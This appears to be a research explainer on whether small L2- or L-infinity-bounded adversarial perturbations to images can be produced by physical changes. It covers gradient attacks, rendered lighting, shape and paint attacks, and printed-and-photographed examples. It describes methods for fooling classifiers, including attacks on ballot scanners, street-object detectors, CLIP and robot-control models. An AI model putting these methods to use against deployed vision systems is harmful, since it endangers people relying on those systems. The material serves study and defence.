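# Are adversarial examples bounded in L2 or L-infinity physically realisable?

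## What do L2 and L-infinity bounds limit, and what does "physically realisable" mean?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, although the input's correct label has not changed. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, slightly changed the pixel values of a panda photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

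The panda attack altered only an image file, and most research since then has also studied attacks on files. The attacker edits pixel values directly, and a rule limits the size of the edit, usually by capping its L2 or L-infinity norm (two ways of measuring the size of a list of changes). Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, distinguish these attacks from physical ones by what the attacker controls. Editing pixels requires access to the camera or to the memory that holds its images, whereas a physical attacker can change only objects and surroundings, which the camera then captures.

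People disagree about whether the small edits studied in the research literature can come about that way, partly because "physically realisable" can mean at least three different things. It helps to describe the norms, the standard attacks and the camera before separating these meanings.

### Images, perturbations and the two norms

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each is normally a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 to make the values run from 0 to 1, which is why bounds are written as fractions like 8/255, meaning eight steps on the original scale.

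Call the list x and its length n. A classifier f is a function that takes such a list and returns a label. The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original, so the altered image is x + δ. The two norms measure δ as follows:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The L2 norm of a perturbation is the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one, treated as points in 150,528 dimensions. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many other values change. A norm bound, ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have, and the norm ball is the set of all images within that bound of the original. The L-infinity ball is a box, because each value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. The L2 ball is a sphere, since the squared changes to all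 the values can add up to at most ε².

The difference matters more than it may seem to. Here are some changes to a 224 by 224 colour image, measured both ways:

| Change | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 8/255 | about 12.2 |
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 4/255 | about 6.1 |
| Every value moves by 2/255 | 2/255 | about 3.0 |
| Three pixels go from black to white | 255/255 | 3 |
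| Every value in a 50 by 50 pixel square moves by half the range | about 128/255 | about 43 |

The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 388 × 8/255, or about 12.2. An L2 bound of 3, spread evenly, allows a change of 3/388 per value, or about 2/255.

An attacker with an L-infinity bound of 8/255 can change every pixel, but only slightly. With an L2 bound of 3, the attacker can either change every pixel by even less or change three pixels drastically. The last row represents a patch, a region whose pixels can change by any amount while the rest of the scene stays the same. This patch covers only 5% of the image, but it far exceeds both bounds.

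An L2 figure also means little without the image size. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of only 1.7.

Researchers still use these units. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of models built to resist attack, uses L-infinity bounds of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a standard collection of ordinary-sized photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses ImageNet models trained and tested at 4/255.

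### Why early papers bounded the norm

The first of these papers did not set a bound at all. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that would do the job. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they posed this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

They could solve it only approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Over 64 examples on the classifier AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7/255 per value.

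The experiment needs a picture's correct label to stay the same, so it requires the change to have a small norm. If an attacker may change a picture of a dog as much as they like, they can turn it into a picture of a cat, and a classifier that then answers "cat" is correct. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that an imperceptibly small change does not normally alter what a picture shows. They therefore used a small norm as a proxy for a change that a person would not notice, and so for an unchanged label, without having to show thousands of pictures to human judges.

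Goodfellow and colleagues gave a second reason, based on hardware. An ordinary digital image keeps 8 bits per value and discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should give the same answer whenever ‖δ‖∞ is below that precision, because the sensor or file format would discard the change. The panda example fits this argument fairly well, since its perturbation was about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

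This argument does not cover the benchmark bounds of 4/255 and 8/255, though, because they are four and eight steps, which any 8-bit file can record. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a different justification for a bound of about 64/255 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits: the images are almost entirely pure black or white, and people can still read the digits. Only the argument from human perception covers the bounds in actual use, and early researchers knew that it was loose. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which set out the L2 and L-infinity measures alongside L0 (a count of how many pixels changed), acknowledged that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and used all three because most existing work did.

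Norm bounds were also convenient. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) criticised the practice in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, but attributed its appeal to simplicity, because the problem is well posed, any small pattern of pixels is allowed, and nobody needs to know how a camera forms an image. The convention was established by 2018, when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may add any perturbation with a norm up to ε.

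### How an attack finds the perturbation

Both standard methods use the loss, L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier's output on image x moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does it in one move:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

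The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small increase in each image value. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε then changes every value by as much as an L-infinity bound of ε allows. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values, this would be the best possible attack within that bound.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain how such slight changes can have a large effect. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its own weight, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of values, here 150,528. The effect grows with n even though the bound stays the same. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing on average, because the changes cancel out. The attack depends on moving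 a very large number of values in the right direction at once, which matters when a printer and a lens come between the computed pattern and the classifier. On the handwritten digits, with ε at about 64/255, the single step gave one simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Real networks are not linear, so several small steps find worse perturbations than one big one. Projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats this update:

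xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point inside its norm ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Apply the projection Π, which returns the image to the nearest point of the norm ball if the step has left it.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising or the steps run out.

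For an L-infinity bound, the projection clips each value. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) clip 8-bit images so that no value ends up more than ε from where it began or outside the range 0 to 255. For an L2 bound, the attacker typically scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) describes ImageNet models trained against L2 attacks of three steps, each two thirds of ε long.

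Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the starting point mattered. They ran the method from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That made the method a natural test, and a natural training tool. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a contest:

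choose model parameters θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), the maximum running over all δ in the allowed set S

They chose S to capture perceptual similarity between images, took the L-infinity ball as a natural case, and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future work.

There is no camera anywhere in these formulas. The attack treats 150,528 numbers as 150,528 separate dials and turns each one as it pleases.

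### From a scene to pixel values

Outside the file nobody has those dials. Light leaves the sun or a lamp and strikes a surface, and part of it bounces off, in an amount and a colour that depend on the paint, the material and the angle. A lens gathers some of that light and blurs it slightly. The sensor measures what arrives at each point, with some random error. Then the camera's software fills in missing colours, adjusts the white balance and the contrast, and often compresses the file, and the classifier's own code crops and resizes the result. Image formation is the name for this whole process, and a compact way to write it is

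x = r(s)

where s is the scene (objects, surfaces, lights, the position of the camera, anything stuck to its lens) and r is everything that turns the scene into pixel values. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, used nearly this notation for computer-generated scenes. Their r was a rendering program that took in the shape of a surface, its material and the lighting, and the classifier then worked on the rendered picture, giving f(r(s)) for the chain as a whole.

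Two photographs of the same unchanged scene differ, so with a real camera r is not quite a function. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that pixel values varied significantly over short intervals even in controlled conditions. r(s) is best treated as one draw from the range of pictures the scene could produce.

A digital attacker looks for a δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong, while a physical attacker looks for a changed scene, s′, that makes f(r(s′)) wrong. Very often the physical search starts with the digital one. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a review, describes the usual physical attack as three stages: compute a perturbation digitally, turn it into something physical, and test it through a sensor. Errors can arise when a printer cannot match a colour and when the camera distorts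 the scene.

### Three meanings of "realisable"

The strictest meaning is reproducing the perturbation: changing the scene so that the camera records the intended perturbed image. In symbols, is there a scene s′ with

r(s′) ≈ r(s) + δ?

The sign has to be "approximately equal" because no camera would reproduce the intended picture exactly. In the 2025 experiments on printed patches, an average of 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital patch and its print. The definition therefore needs a tolerance, and the size of δ is a natural scale for setting it. If the camera's picture differs from the intended one by as much as the perturbation, little of the perturbation may be left.

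A looser meaning is reproducing the error: changing the scene so that the model makes the intended mistake, whatever the exact pixels recorded. Here the requirement is

f(r(s′)) = the attacker's label, while a person would still give the old one

Most physical experiments have measured this, starting with *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which fed photographs of printed adversarial images back to a classifier. People also commonly mean this when they call a patch or a sticker a physically realisable attack. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) models such attacks as a rectangle, placed anywhere in the image, inside which each value may change by as much as 255/255. That bound does not restrict how much each value can change, so even when an attack of this type succeeds completely, it does not show whether a perturbation inside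 a small norm ball could succeed.

One of these meanings implies the other, but not vice versa. A camera that recorded x + δ exactly would reproduce the error, because the classifier's only input is the pixel values. An approximate copy might not. A scene can also cause the error through pixel changes that look nothing like the computed δ. If r(s′) causes the error and lies within ε of r(s), it is still a norm-bounded adversarial example made by physical means, even if its pattern differs from the one the attacker computed.

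In the remaining sense, a change is physically realisable if a plausible attacker could make it. If A is the set of scenes that a given attacker could bring about, s′ must belong to A. Whether it does depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), a general treatment of the gap between a classifier's numerical inputs and the objects they represent, lists the transformations available to the attacker and plausibility on manual inspection as separate conditions. Gilmer and colleagues similarly separate the need to carry out an attack physically from the limits that come from human observers, so a change can be easy to make and impossible to hide, or the reverse.

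In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) trained four models to tell filled ballot bubbles from blank ones in greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. They attacked the models under several norms, printed 144,000 adversarial examples on a laser printer, scanned them, and used a second network to clean up the scans before classification. A panel of six election security experts chose the noise levels they considered imperceptible. These were 16/255 for L-infinity and 2 for L2, which is about 11/255 per pixel when spread evenly over all 2,000 pixels.

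By the standard above, the printer and scanner did not reproduce the perturbation. Under the L-infinity attack, the root mean square difference between the printed and digital perturbations was 0.062 on what appears to be a zero-to-one scale, about as large as the biggest change the attack allowed (16/255, or 0.063). Under the L2 attack, the difference was 0.058, while the perturbation itself was at most 0.045. Some of the difference may come from a uniform change in contrast rather than distortion of the pattern, and this measure can't distinguish the two.

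Whether the attack still worked after printing depended on the model. On the digital files, the L-infinity attack reduced the accuracy of two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, to 0%. After printing and scanning, both classified all 1,000 images correctly. The attack cut the accuracy of a third network, CaiT, to 50% digitally and 54% after printing and scanning. A closer printed copy did not necessarily make a stronger attack. An attack bounded in the L1 norm (the sum of all the absolute changes) had a larger gap after printing than the L-infinity attack, 0.069, yet the printed version lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 71%, while the printed L-infinity attack had no effect on that network. Kamal and colleagues tried two further measures of closeness and found that none of the three tracked how well the attacks worked after printing.

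An attack that works optically may still lack a plausible attacker. This one requires full knowledge of the model and control of a machine that prints ballots. Kamal and colleagues think both are achievable, because US voting-equipment standards bar manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary, and small vendors without strong cybersecurity teams often print the ballots. In their scenario, the attacker must also act before the ballots go out and can alter only blank bubbles. A voter with a pen or a stranger in the polling station could not make the change.

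## Why might a small pixel change match no physical change?

A ballot printer sets the darkness of the paper point by point. Few other physical changes work that way. Turning up a lamp brightens everything it shines on, and turning a mug moves its whole outline, handle and shadow. This is the basis of an argument that norm balls consist mostly of images no scene would produce:

1. A norm ball lets every pixel value move independently of the others.
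2. Physical causes such as lighting, pose and material move many pixel values together.
3. So most perturbations in the ball match no change in those causes.

The conclusion follows from counting dimensions. Suppose k numbers describe everything an attacker can change about a scene, such as the brightness of each lamp and the angle of the mug. For small changes Δs to those numbers, the camera records approximately

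r(s + Δs) ≈ r(s) + JΔs

where J is a table with one column for each physical number. The column lists how far every pixel value moves when that number goes up by one unit. Whatever the attacker does, the recorded change is a mixture of these k columns. If k is smaller than n, the number of pixel values, the mixtures fill only a thin slice of the norm ball, and a perturbation picked at random from the ball has zero probability of lying exactly on it.

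No camera gives exact matches, so how close the slice comes to a perturbation matters more than whether it contains it. If the slice has k dimensions and the image has n values, then on average k/n of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the slice. In 2018, Liu and colleagues described the lighting of a scene with 147 numbers. A 224 by 224 colour image has 1,024 times as many values, so the closest match from changing that lighting would typically capture about a thousandth of a random perturbation's squared length. This is only a guide, because attackers don't pick perturbations at random.

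The second premise has some physics behind it. For a matte object under distant lights, ignoring cast shadows, the formula that Liu and colleagues used is roughly

brightness of a point = surface colour × Σᵢ (strength of light pattern i) × (a factor that depends only on which way the surface faces)

The light patterns are spherical harmonics, a standard series that starts with even light from all sides and adds finer and finer patterns. Neighbouring points on a wall have the same paint and face the same way, so this formula always gives them the same brightness, and no change in the lights can brighten one and darken the other. Adding finer light patterns would barely change the shading, because a matte surface blurs them out. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result that the first two orders of the series reproduce the shading to within about 1% of pixel intensity.

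### A case with four pixels

Take four grey pixels in a row and the perturbation

δ = ε(1, −1, 1, −1)

which brightens the first pixel, darkens the second, and so on. Suppose the attacker controls only two things. One is a lamp that brightens all four pixels equally, in the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). The other is a shading gradient that brightens the left half and darkens the right, in the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1).

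To see how well these can imitate δ, multiply the patterns entry by entry and add up. For the lamp the sum is ε(1 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 0, and for the gradient it is ε(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0. Both patterns are therefore orthogonal (at right angles) to δ. If the attacker uses an amount a of the first and c of the second, the squared distance from the target is

4ε² + 4a² + 4c²

which is smallest when a and c are both zero. The best approximation to the perturbation is to leave the scene alone. Measuring the distance with the L-infinity norm gives the same answer, since the first two pixels always move together while δ moves them in opposite directions.

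The perturbation δ changes each pixel by only ε, but making ε smaller wouldn't help, because whether a physical change can match δ depends on which changes the attacker can make. An attacker who could also paint stripes on the surface would match δ perfectly.

### Attacking a rendered scene instead of an image

Zeng and colleagues tested the argument on computer-generated pictures in 2017. Their first renderer was a neural network that turned three sets of numbers into an image: surface normals (which way the surface faces at each point of the picture), illumination (how much light arrives from each direction) and material (how the surface reflects it). The renderer was differentiable, so it could pass the gradient of the classifier's loss back to those numbers. With the camera fixed, an attack could then adjust the scene in small steps, as it would normally adjust pixels.

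The team trained two classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34, to sort objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, into 55 categories. They attacked 233 pictures that both networks had labelled correctly. The physical attacks could change each pixel value by at most 18/255, and the program clipped any larger change. In the table below, each trial is one picture, and the pixel change is the root mean square over all colour values, converted from Zeng and colleagues' measure.

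| What the attack changed | Success on AlexNet | Pixel change | Success on ResNet-34 | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100% | 0.8/255 | 99.6% | 0.8/255 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 1.6/255 | 88.4% | 1.4/255 |
| Illumination | 29.6% | 3.8/255 | 14.2% | 4.3/255 |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.8/255 | 3.4% | 8.1/255 |
| All three physical sets | 94.4% | 2.7/255 | 94.8% | 2.4/255 |

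Attacks on surface normals had a high success rate, but they have almost as much freedom as attacks that edit pixels. The map of normals has two numbers for every pixel, and changing one of them affects the image only locally. A real object with a separately tilted facet for each pixel would be very hard to make. Changes to illumination or material affect the whole object at once, and attacks that used them mostly failed, even when the resulting pixel changes were several times larger.

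Some attacks did succeed. Clipping changed very few pixels (on ResNet-34, an average of 6.3 per attack for normals, 1.6 for illumination and none for material), so the successful attacks are close to genuine renderings that fool a classifier from inside an L-infinity ball of 18/255. That is more than four times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255, but it rules out the strongest version of the argument, that a norm ball of this kind contains no harmful physical changes.

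Lighting changes were more effective on a second task, in which Zeng and colleagues attacked a system that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Changing the lighting produced a wrong answer in 48.7% of cases, compared with 96.3% for changing pixels and 8.3% for changing material.

These attacks could use any perturbation that worked, but in a separate test the team tried to reproduce particular ones. They took the images from the successful pixel attacks on AlexNet and searched for physical parameters whose rendering would match each image, minimising the sum of the absolute pixel differences. They tried two optimisers, each with three learning rates, but the differences stayed mostly constant. AlexNet still gave the attack's wrong label in only 8 of the 233 cases, and it gave the correct label in the vast majority of the rest.

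Zeng and colleagues then repeated the direct attacks with Blender, a 3D graphics program that produces more realistic pictures but supplies no gradients. The attacker could change 14 numbers: five for the lighting and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. To estimate a gradient, the attack changed one number at a time by a small amount and rendered the scene again. It penalised the squared pixel change instead of setting a fixed bound. Out of 102 pictures, pixel attacks succeeded on 99 for AlexNet and all 102 for ResNet-34, while physical attacks succeeded on 14 for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34.

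Some of the few successes depended on combining physical changes. In one, rotating the object had little effect by itself, but adding the rotation to a colour change cut the network's performance by a further 26%.

### Bounding the cause instead of the pixels

A pixel penalty can be large even when the physical change is small. If an object with a sharp edge moves by one pixel, the values along the edge may change by half the range, although a person would hardly notice. In 2018, Liu and colleagues therefore bounded the physical parameters instead of the pixels, using what they called parametric norm-balls. In one experiment, each lighting coefficient could change by at most 0.1. In another, each point on an object's surface could move by at most 0.002 along each axis, in the units of their 3D models.

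They wrote a renderer that calculated its derivatives exactly from the physics of matte surfaces, whereas Zeng's experiment used a network that had learned to imitate a renderer. An attack took a few seconds, and changes to either lighting or shape could fool a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs. Many of the resulting examples also fooled networks that the attack had not used. Of 5,000 such examples, the lighting changes fooled AlexNet 81.2% of the time and DenseNet 43.5%, and the shape changes 70.3% and 40.1%.

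Adversarial lighting carried over to new camera angles much better than adversarial shapes did. When the team optimised the lighting for five views of an object, it fooled the classifier in 64.2% of all the views tested, compared with 3.6% for shapes. They also tried a model of daylight with three numbers, two for the position of the sun and one for the haziness of the air. Some skies still fooled the classifier, but they were harder to find with so few numbers to adjust.

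To check their renderings against real photographs, Liu and colleagues trained small classifiers with and without rendered lighting examples and tested them on 500 photographs of oranges lit with patterns from a projector. Accuracy was 4.6% with ordinary training, 40.4% after adding images with random lighting, and 65.8% after adding images with adversarial lighting. The test covered only one kind of fruit in one laboratory, but the rendered lighting evidently had something in common with real lighting.

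Physical changes can still fall outside the usual norm balls. In the examples Liu and colleagues published for comparison, the pixel changes had L-infinity norms of about 31/255, 135/255 and 209/255. The pictures still look natural, while pixel attacks of equal size look like heavy noise. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learned the allowed changes from data. They trained a generator on pairs of photographs of the same scene under different lighting, then bounded the generator's small set of internal variables.

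### Repainting breaks the second premise

Paint is the main exception. A pixel's value is roughly the surface's albedo (the fraction of light it reflects) times the light falling on it. Suppose a point with an albedo of 0.50 receives light of strength 0.8, which gives a pixel value of 0.40. To raise that value by 4/255, the attacker repaints the point with an albedo of about 0.52. Repainting every other point in its own shade reproduces the whole perturbation. Zeng and colleagues conceded that pixel perturbations are consistent with point-by-point changes of albedo, though almost never with causes that act on a whole object.

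So the argument fails for a painter, at least in theory. In practice, a painter cannot paint the sky, no paint reflects more light than falls on it, and printing and distance both destroy fine detail. The match also holds for only one camera position. If the camera moves, the painted spots no longer line up with the pixels, and the classifier receives a different image, which has its own worst perturbation. Ten photographs from ten positions contain ten times as many pixel values, but the object still has only one coat of paint. An attacker who wants a specified perturbation in every photograph therefore again has too few free choices in the paint to produce them all.

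Researchers have mostly studied attacks that change how an object is painted. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed attacks that use differentiable rendering and counted 15 that changed an object's texture, 7 its geometry, 5 its pose and only 2 the illumination. The tools have since improved a lot. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connected Unreal Engine, a photorealistic game engine, to the differentiable renderer Mitsuba, so that attacks could optimise the paint on an object as it appears in the finished scene. These attacks cut classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%, a drop the paper compares to those from unbounded attacks. On a painted sphere, only the part facing the camera changed much.

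In July 2026 the same group used this approach for a broader test in *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026). They ran standard L-infinity attacks on the texture of ten kinds of street object and kept each texture value within 128/255 of the original. This bound was 16 times the common 8/255, and it applied to the paint, not to the camera's image. They sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, attack method and object detector, and discarded 14 in which the detector missed even the unpainted object. In 40 of the remaining 86, the attack succeeded by pushing a detection score below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

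Results depended most on the object. All eight attacks on traffic lights worked and none of the ten on fire hydrants did, perhaps because a detector recognises a hydrant mainly by its outline, which paint can't alter. The camera path had the second-largest effect. With a fixed, raised camera, 78% of attacks succeeded, compared with 20% when the camera flew past.

The team also painted a car with one texture, this time with no effective bound, and kept it the same throughout. From the fixed, raised viewpoint, the detection score was 0 in all nine weather and lighting conditions. A random texture also brought the score down to 0.10 or less in five of the nine, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Along the other four camera paths, the average score with the optimised texture was 0.71. This fits the counting argument, since a single texture can work very well from one view but only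 moderately well from the rest.

The lamps in the four-pixel case, like the sun, change many pixels together, but a projector sends a separate amount of light to each spot. *VIPA* (2026) models this for an attack that has to work from several viewpoints. The light reaching a surface point depends on the matching pixel of the projected pattern, after the projector has converted it to brightness and its lens has blurred it. Apart from the blur, an attacker with a projector can change how a surface looks almost as freely as one with paint.

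### What a failed search can show

The counting argument is a proof, given its assumptions, but it covers perturbations in general. We need experiments to tell whether a physical change comes close to the particular perturbations that attacks compute, and the evidence on that is mostly the 8 cases out of 233.

That experiment's result is weaker evidence than it seems. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that their optimisers might have missed a match that exists, and that a stronger optimiser could find more physical adversarial examples. The renderer's parameters also included two surface values for every pixel. If the search was free to change them, it should have been able to move the image at least part of the way towards its target, yet the distance hardly fell. Limits of the optimiser or the rendering network may explain this as much as the physics does.

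Later work suggests that gradient searches over a handful of physical parameters may miss errors. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used a search that needs no gradients. It samples many settings, keeps those on which the classifier does worst, samples new settings around them and repeats. On simple artificial data, this search found errors with 20 dimensions, whereas earlier researchers had found that projected gradient descent worked only above about 60.

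The team then applied it to physically based renderings of ShapeNet objects. Small changes to the camera caused ResNet-18 to misclassify 71% of the pictures it had previously got right, and the average change in camera position was 1.83% of the allowed range. Changes to the lights caused it to misclassify 42%. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, did worse, misclassifying 85% after camera changes and 65% after lighting changes.

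These rates are far above the 14 and 6 successes out of 102 with Blender, but the search method doesn't explain the whole difference. Madan and colleagues set no limit on the pixel change, and their classifiers were only moderately accurate before the search. They were also looking for errors rather than for a match to a given δ, as is true of the textures in *UNDREAM* and *ALLUDE*. Better renderers have made it easier to fool a model by changing the scene, but these experiments don't change the result of the 2017 matching test.

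### An error needs less than a match

The four-pixel case shows why the difference between reproducing the perturbation and reproducing the error matters. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights (4, −1, 1, −2), adds the results and makes a mistake if the total rises by more than 3ε. The fast gradient sign method gives the same δ as before, ε(1, −1, 1, −1), because those are the signs of the weights. This δ raises the total by (4 + 1 + 1 + 2)ε = 8ε, far above the 3ε threshold.

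The shading gradient, ε(1, 1, −1, −1), raises the total by (4 − 1 − 1 + 2)ε = 4ε, which is also enough to cause the mistake. It stays within the same L-infinity bound as δ, but it is orthogonal to δ and so useless for imitating it. If the weights were equal in size, (1, −1, 1, −1), the gradient would have no effect on the total. The attack's success therefore depends on whether the classifier happens to be sensitive to a change the attacker can make.

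Real classifiers have many such sensitivities. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search for sets of mutually orthogonal perturbations that each fool a model on the same image. As many as 25 mutually orthogonal directions can each raise the loss at a fifth of the best possible rate. If a fifth is enough, an attacker who can't produce the computed δ has many alternatives.

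The price is a larger change. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues confined projected gradient descent to randomly chosen subspaces of the image. On an ImageNet classifier, success dropped sharply only when the attack could use fewer than about a tenth of the dimensions. Across their experiments, success depended almost entirely on one quantity:

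- for an L-infinity bound, ε × (dimensions available ÷ all dimensions)
- for an L2 bound, ε × √(dimensions available ÷ all dimensions)

An attacker with a tenth of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the L-infinity bound, or about three times the L2 bound, to do as well. Extending the L2 rule to the 147 lighting numbers gives a factor of √1,024, or 32. An L2 bound of 3 would have to grow to 96, which is about 63/255 per value when spread evenly. This is a rough extrapolation, since lighting is not a random subspace and Godfrey and colleagues note that some subspaces are better for attackers than others. Still, the result is similar in size to the pixel changes that Liu and colleagues got from their renderer, and far larger than the bounds used in benchmarks.

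Experiments that drop the pixel bound have found errors by varying very few parameters. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) kept the shape and texture of 3D objects constant and only moved and turned them. According to Hull and colleagues, the classifier Inception-v3 was wrong on 97% of possible poses for objects it recognised in their usual position.

More recent attacks do something similar with light and newer models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, described each of several lamps by an intensity, a radius and two coordinates, and searched for settings that made the image-and-text model CLIP mislabel a picture. The images also degraded models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, including LLaVA-1.6. However, an image generator did the relighting, so some of the pixel changes may be ones no real lamp would cause. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026)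 attacks models that control robots from camera images, using a single spotlight with six adjustable numbers: three for colour, and one each for intensity, height and beam width. The attacker sets these once and uses the same light for every task the robot attempts.

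## What happens when norm-bounded images are printed and photographed?

An attacker with a printer can set the colour of a flat page point by point. If the page is then photographed straight on from close up, the scene adds little distortion, so any damage to the perturbation comes from the printer, the camera and the software around them. The first systematic test of this favourable case dates from 2016.

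### The 2016 printing experiment

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with full knowledge of its weights. They compared three attacks at L-infinity bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255:

- The fast method is the single-step fast gradient sign method.
- The basic iterative method is projected gradient descent from the original image in steps of 1/255. It takes 20 steps at a bound of 16/255 and five at 4/255.
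- The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps, but towards the label that the network considers least likely for that image. A dog might become an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog.

For each attack and bound, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take 102 images, attack them, and print the clean and adversarial versions in pairs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, with a QR code in each corner of the page.
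2. Photograph the page with a phone (a Nexus 5X) in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the paper.
3. Use the QR codes to straighten the photograph, then crop out each picture at its original size. The software typically failed to find a code for 3% to 6% of the images, and the team dropped those.
4. Classify the cropped pictures and compare the results with those for the original files.

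The team took the photographs by hand, deliberately without careful control of the lighting, angle or distance. They also did not adapt the attacks to the printer or the camera, so their results are a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could do.

To measure the damage, they introduced the destruction rate. Let c(x) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be any transformation of an image, here printing, photographing and cropping. Then

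d = Σ c(x) · (1 − c(x_adv)) · c(T(x_adv)) ÷ Σ c(x) · (1 − c(x_adv))

with both sums running over all the images. The denominator counts the images on which the digital attack worked, meaning that the classifier was right about the clean file and wrong about the adversarial one. The numerator counts how many of those it gets right again after the transformation. If an attack works on 50 files and the classifier correctly labels 20 of the photographs, the destruction rate is 40%.

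The table gives the results for the classifier's top-ranked label. The team picked the 102 images at random in the average case. In the prefiltered case, they picked only images on which the digital attack had clearly succeeded.

| Attack | Bound | Accuracy on adversarial files (average case) | Destruction rate (average case) | Destruction rate (prefiltered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16/255 | 36.3% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
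| Fast | 8/255 | 30.4% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| Fast | 4/255 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Fast | 2/255 | 35.3% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16/255 | 28.4% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 8/255 | 26.5% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| Basic iterative | 4/255 | 12.7% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Basic iterative | 2/255 | 28.4% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class | 16/255 | 1.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class | 8/255 | 0.0% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
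| Least likely class | 4/255 | 9.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Least likely class | 2/255 | 20.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Adversarial images made with the fast method at 16/255 stayed almost as effective after being printed and photographed. Inception v3 correctly classified 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, about the same as for the digital files, and 79.8% of the photographed clean images. Images made with the least-likely-class method at 4/255 lost nearly all their effect, with an accuracy of 75.8% on photographed adversarial images and 76.8% on photographed clean ones.

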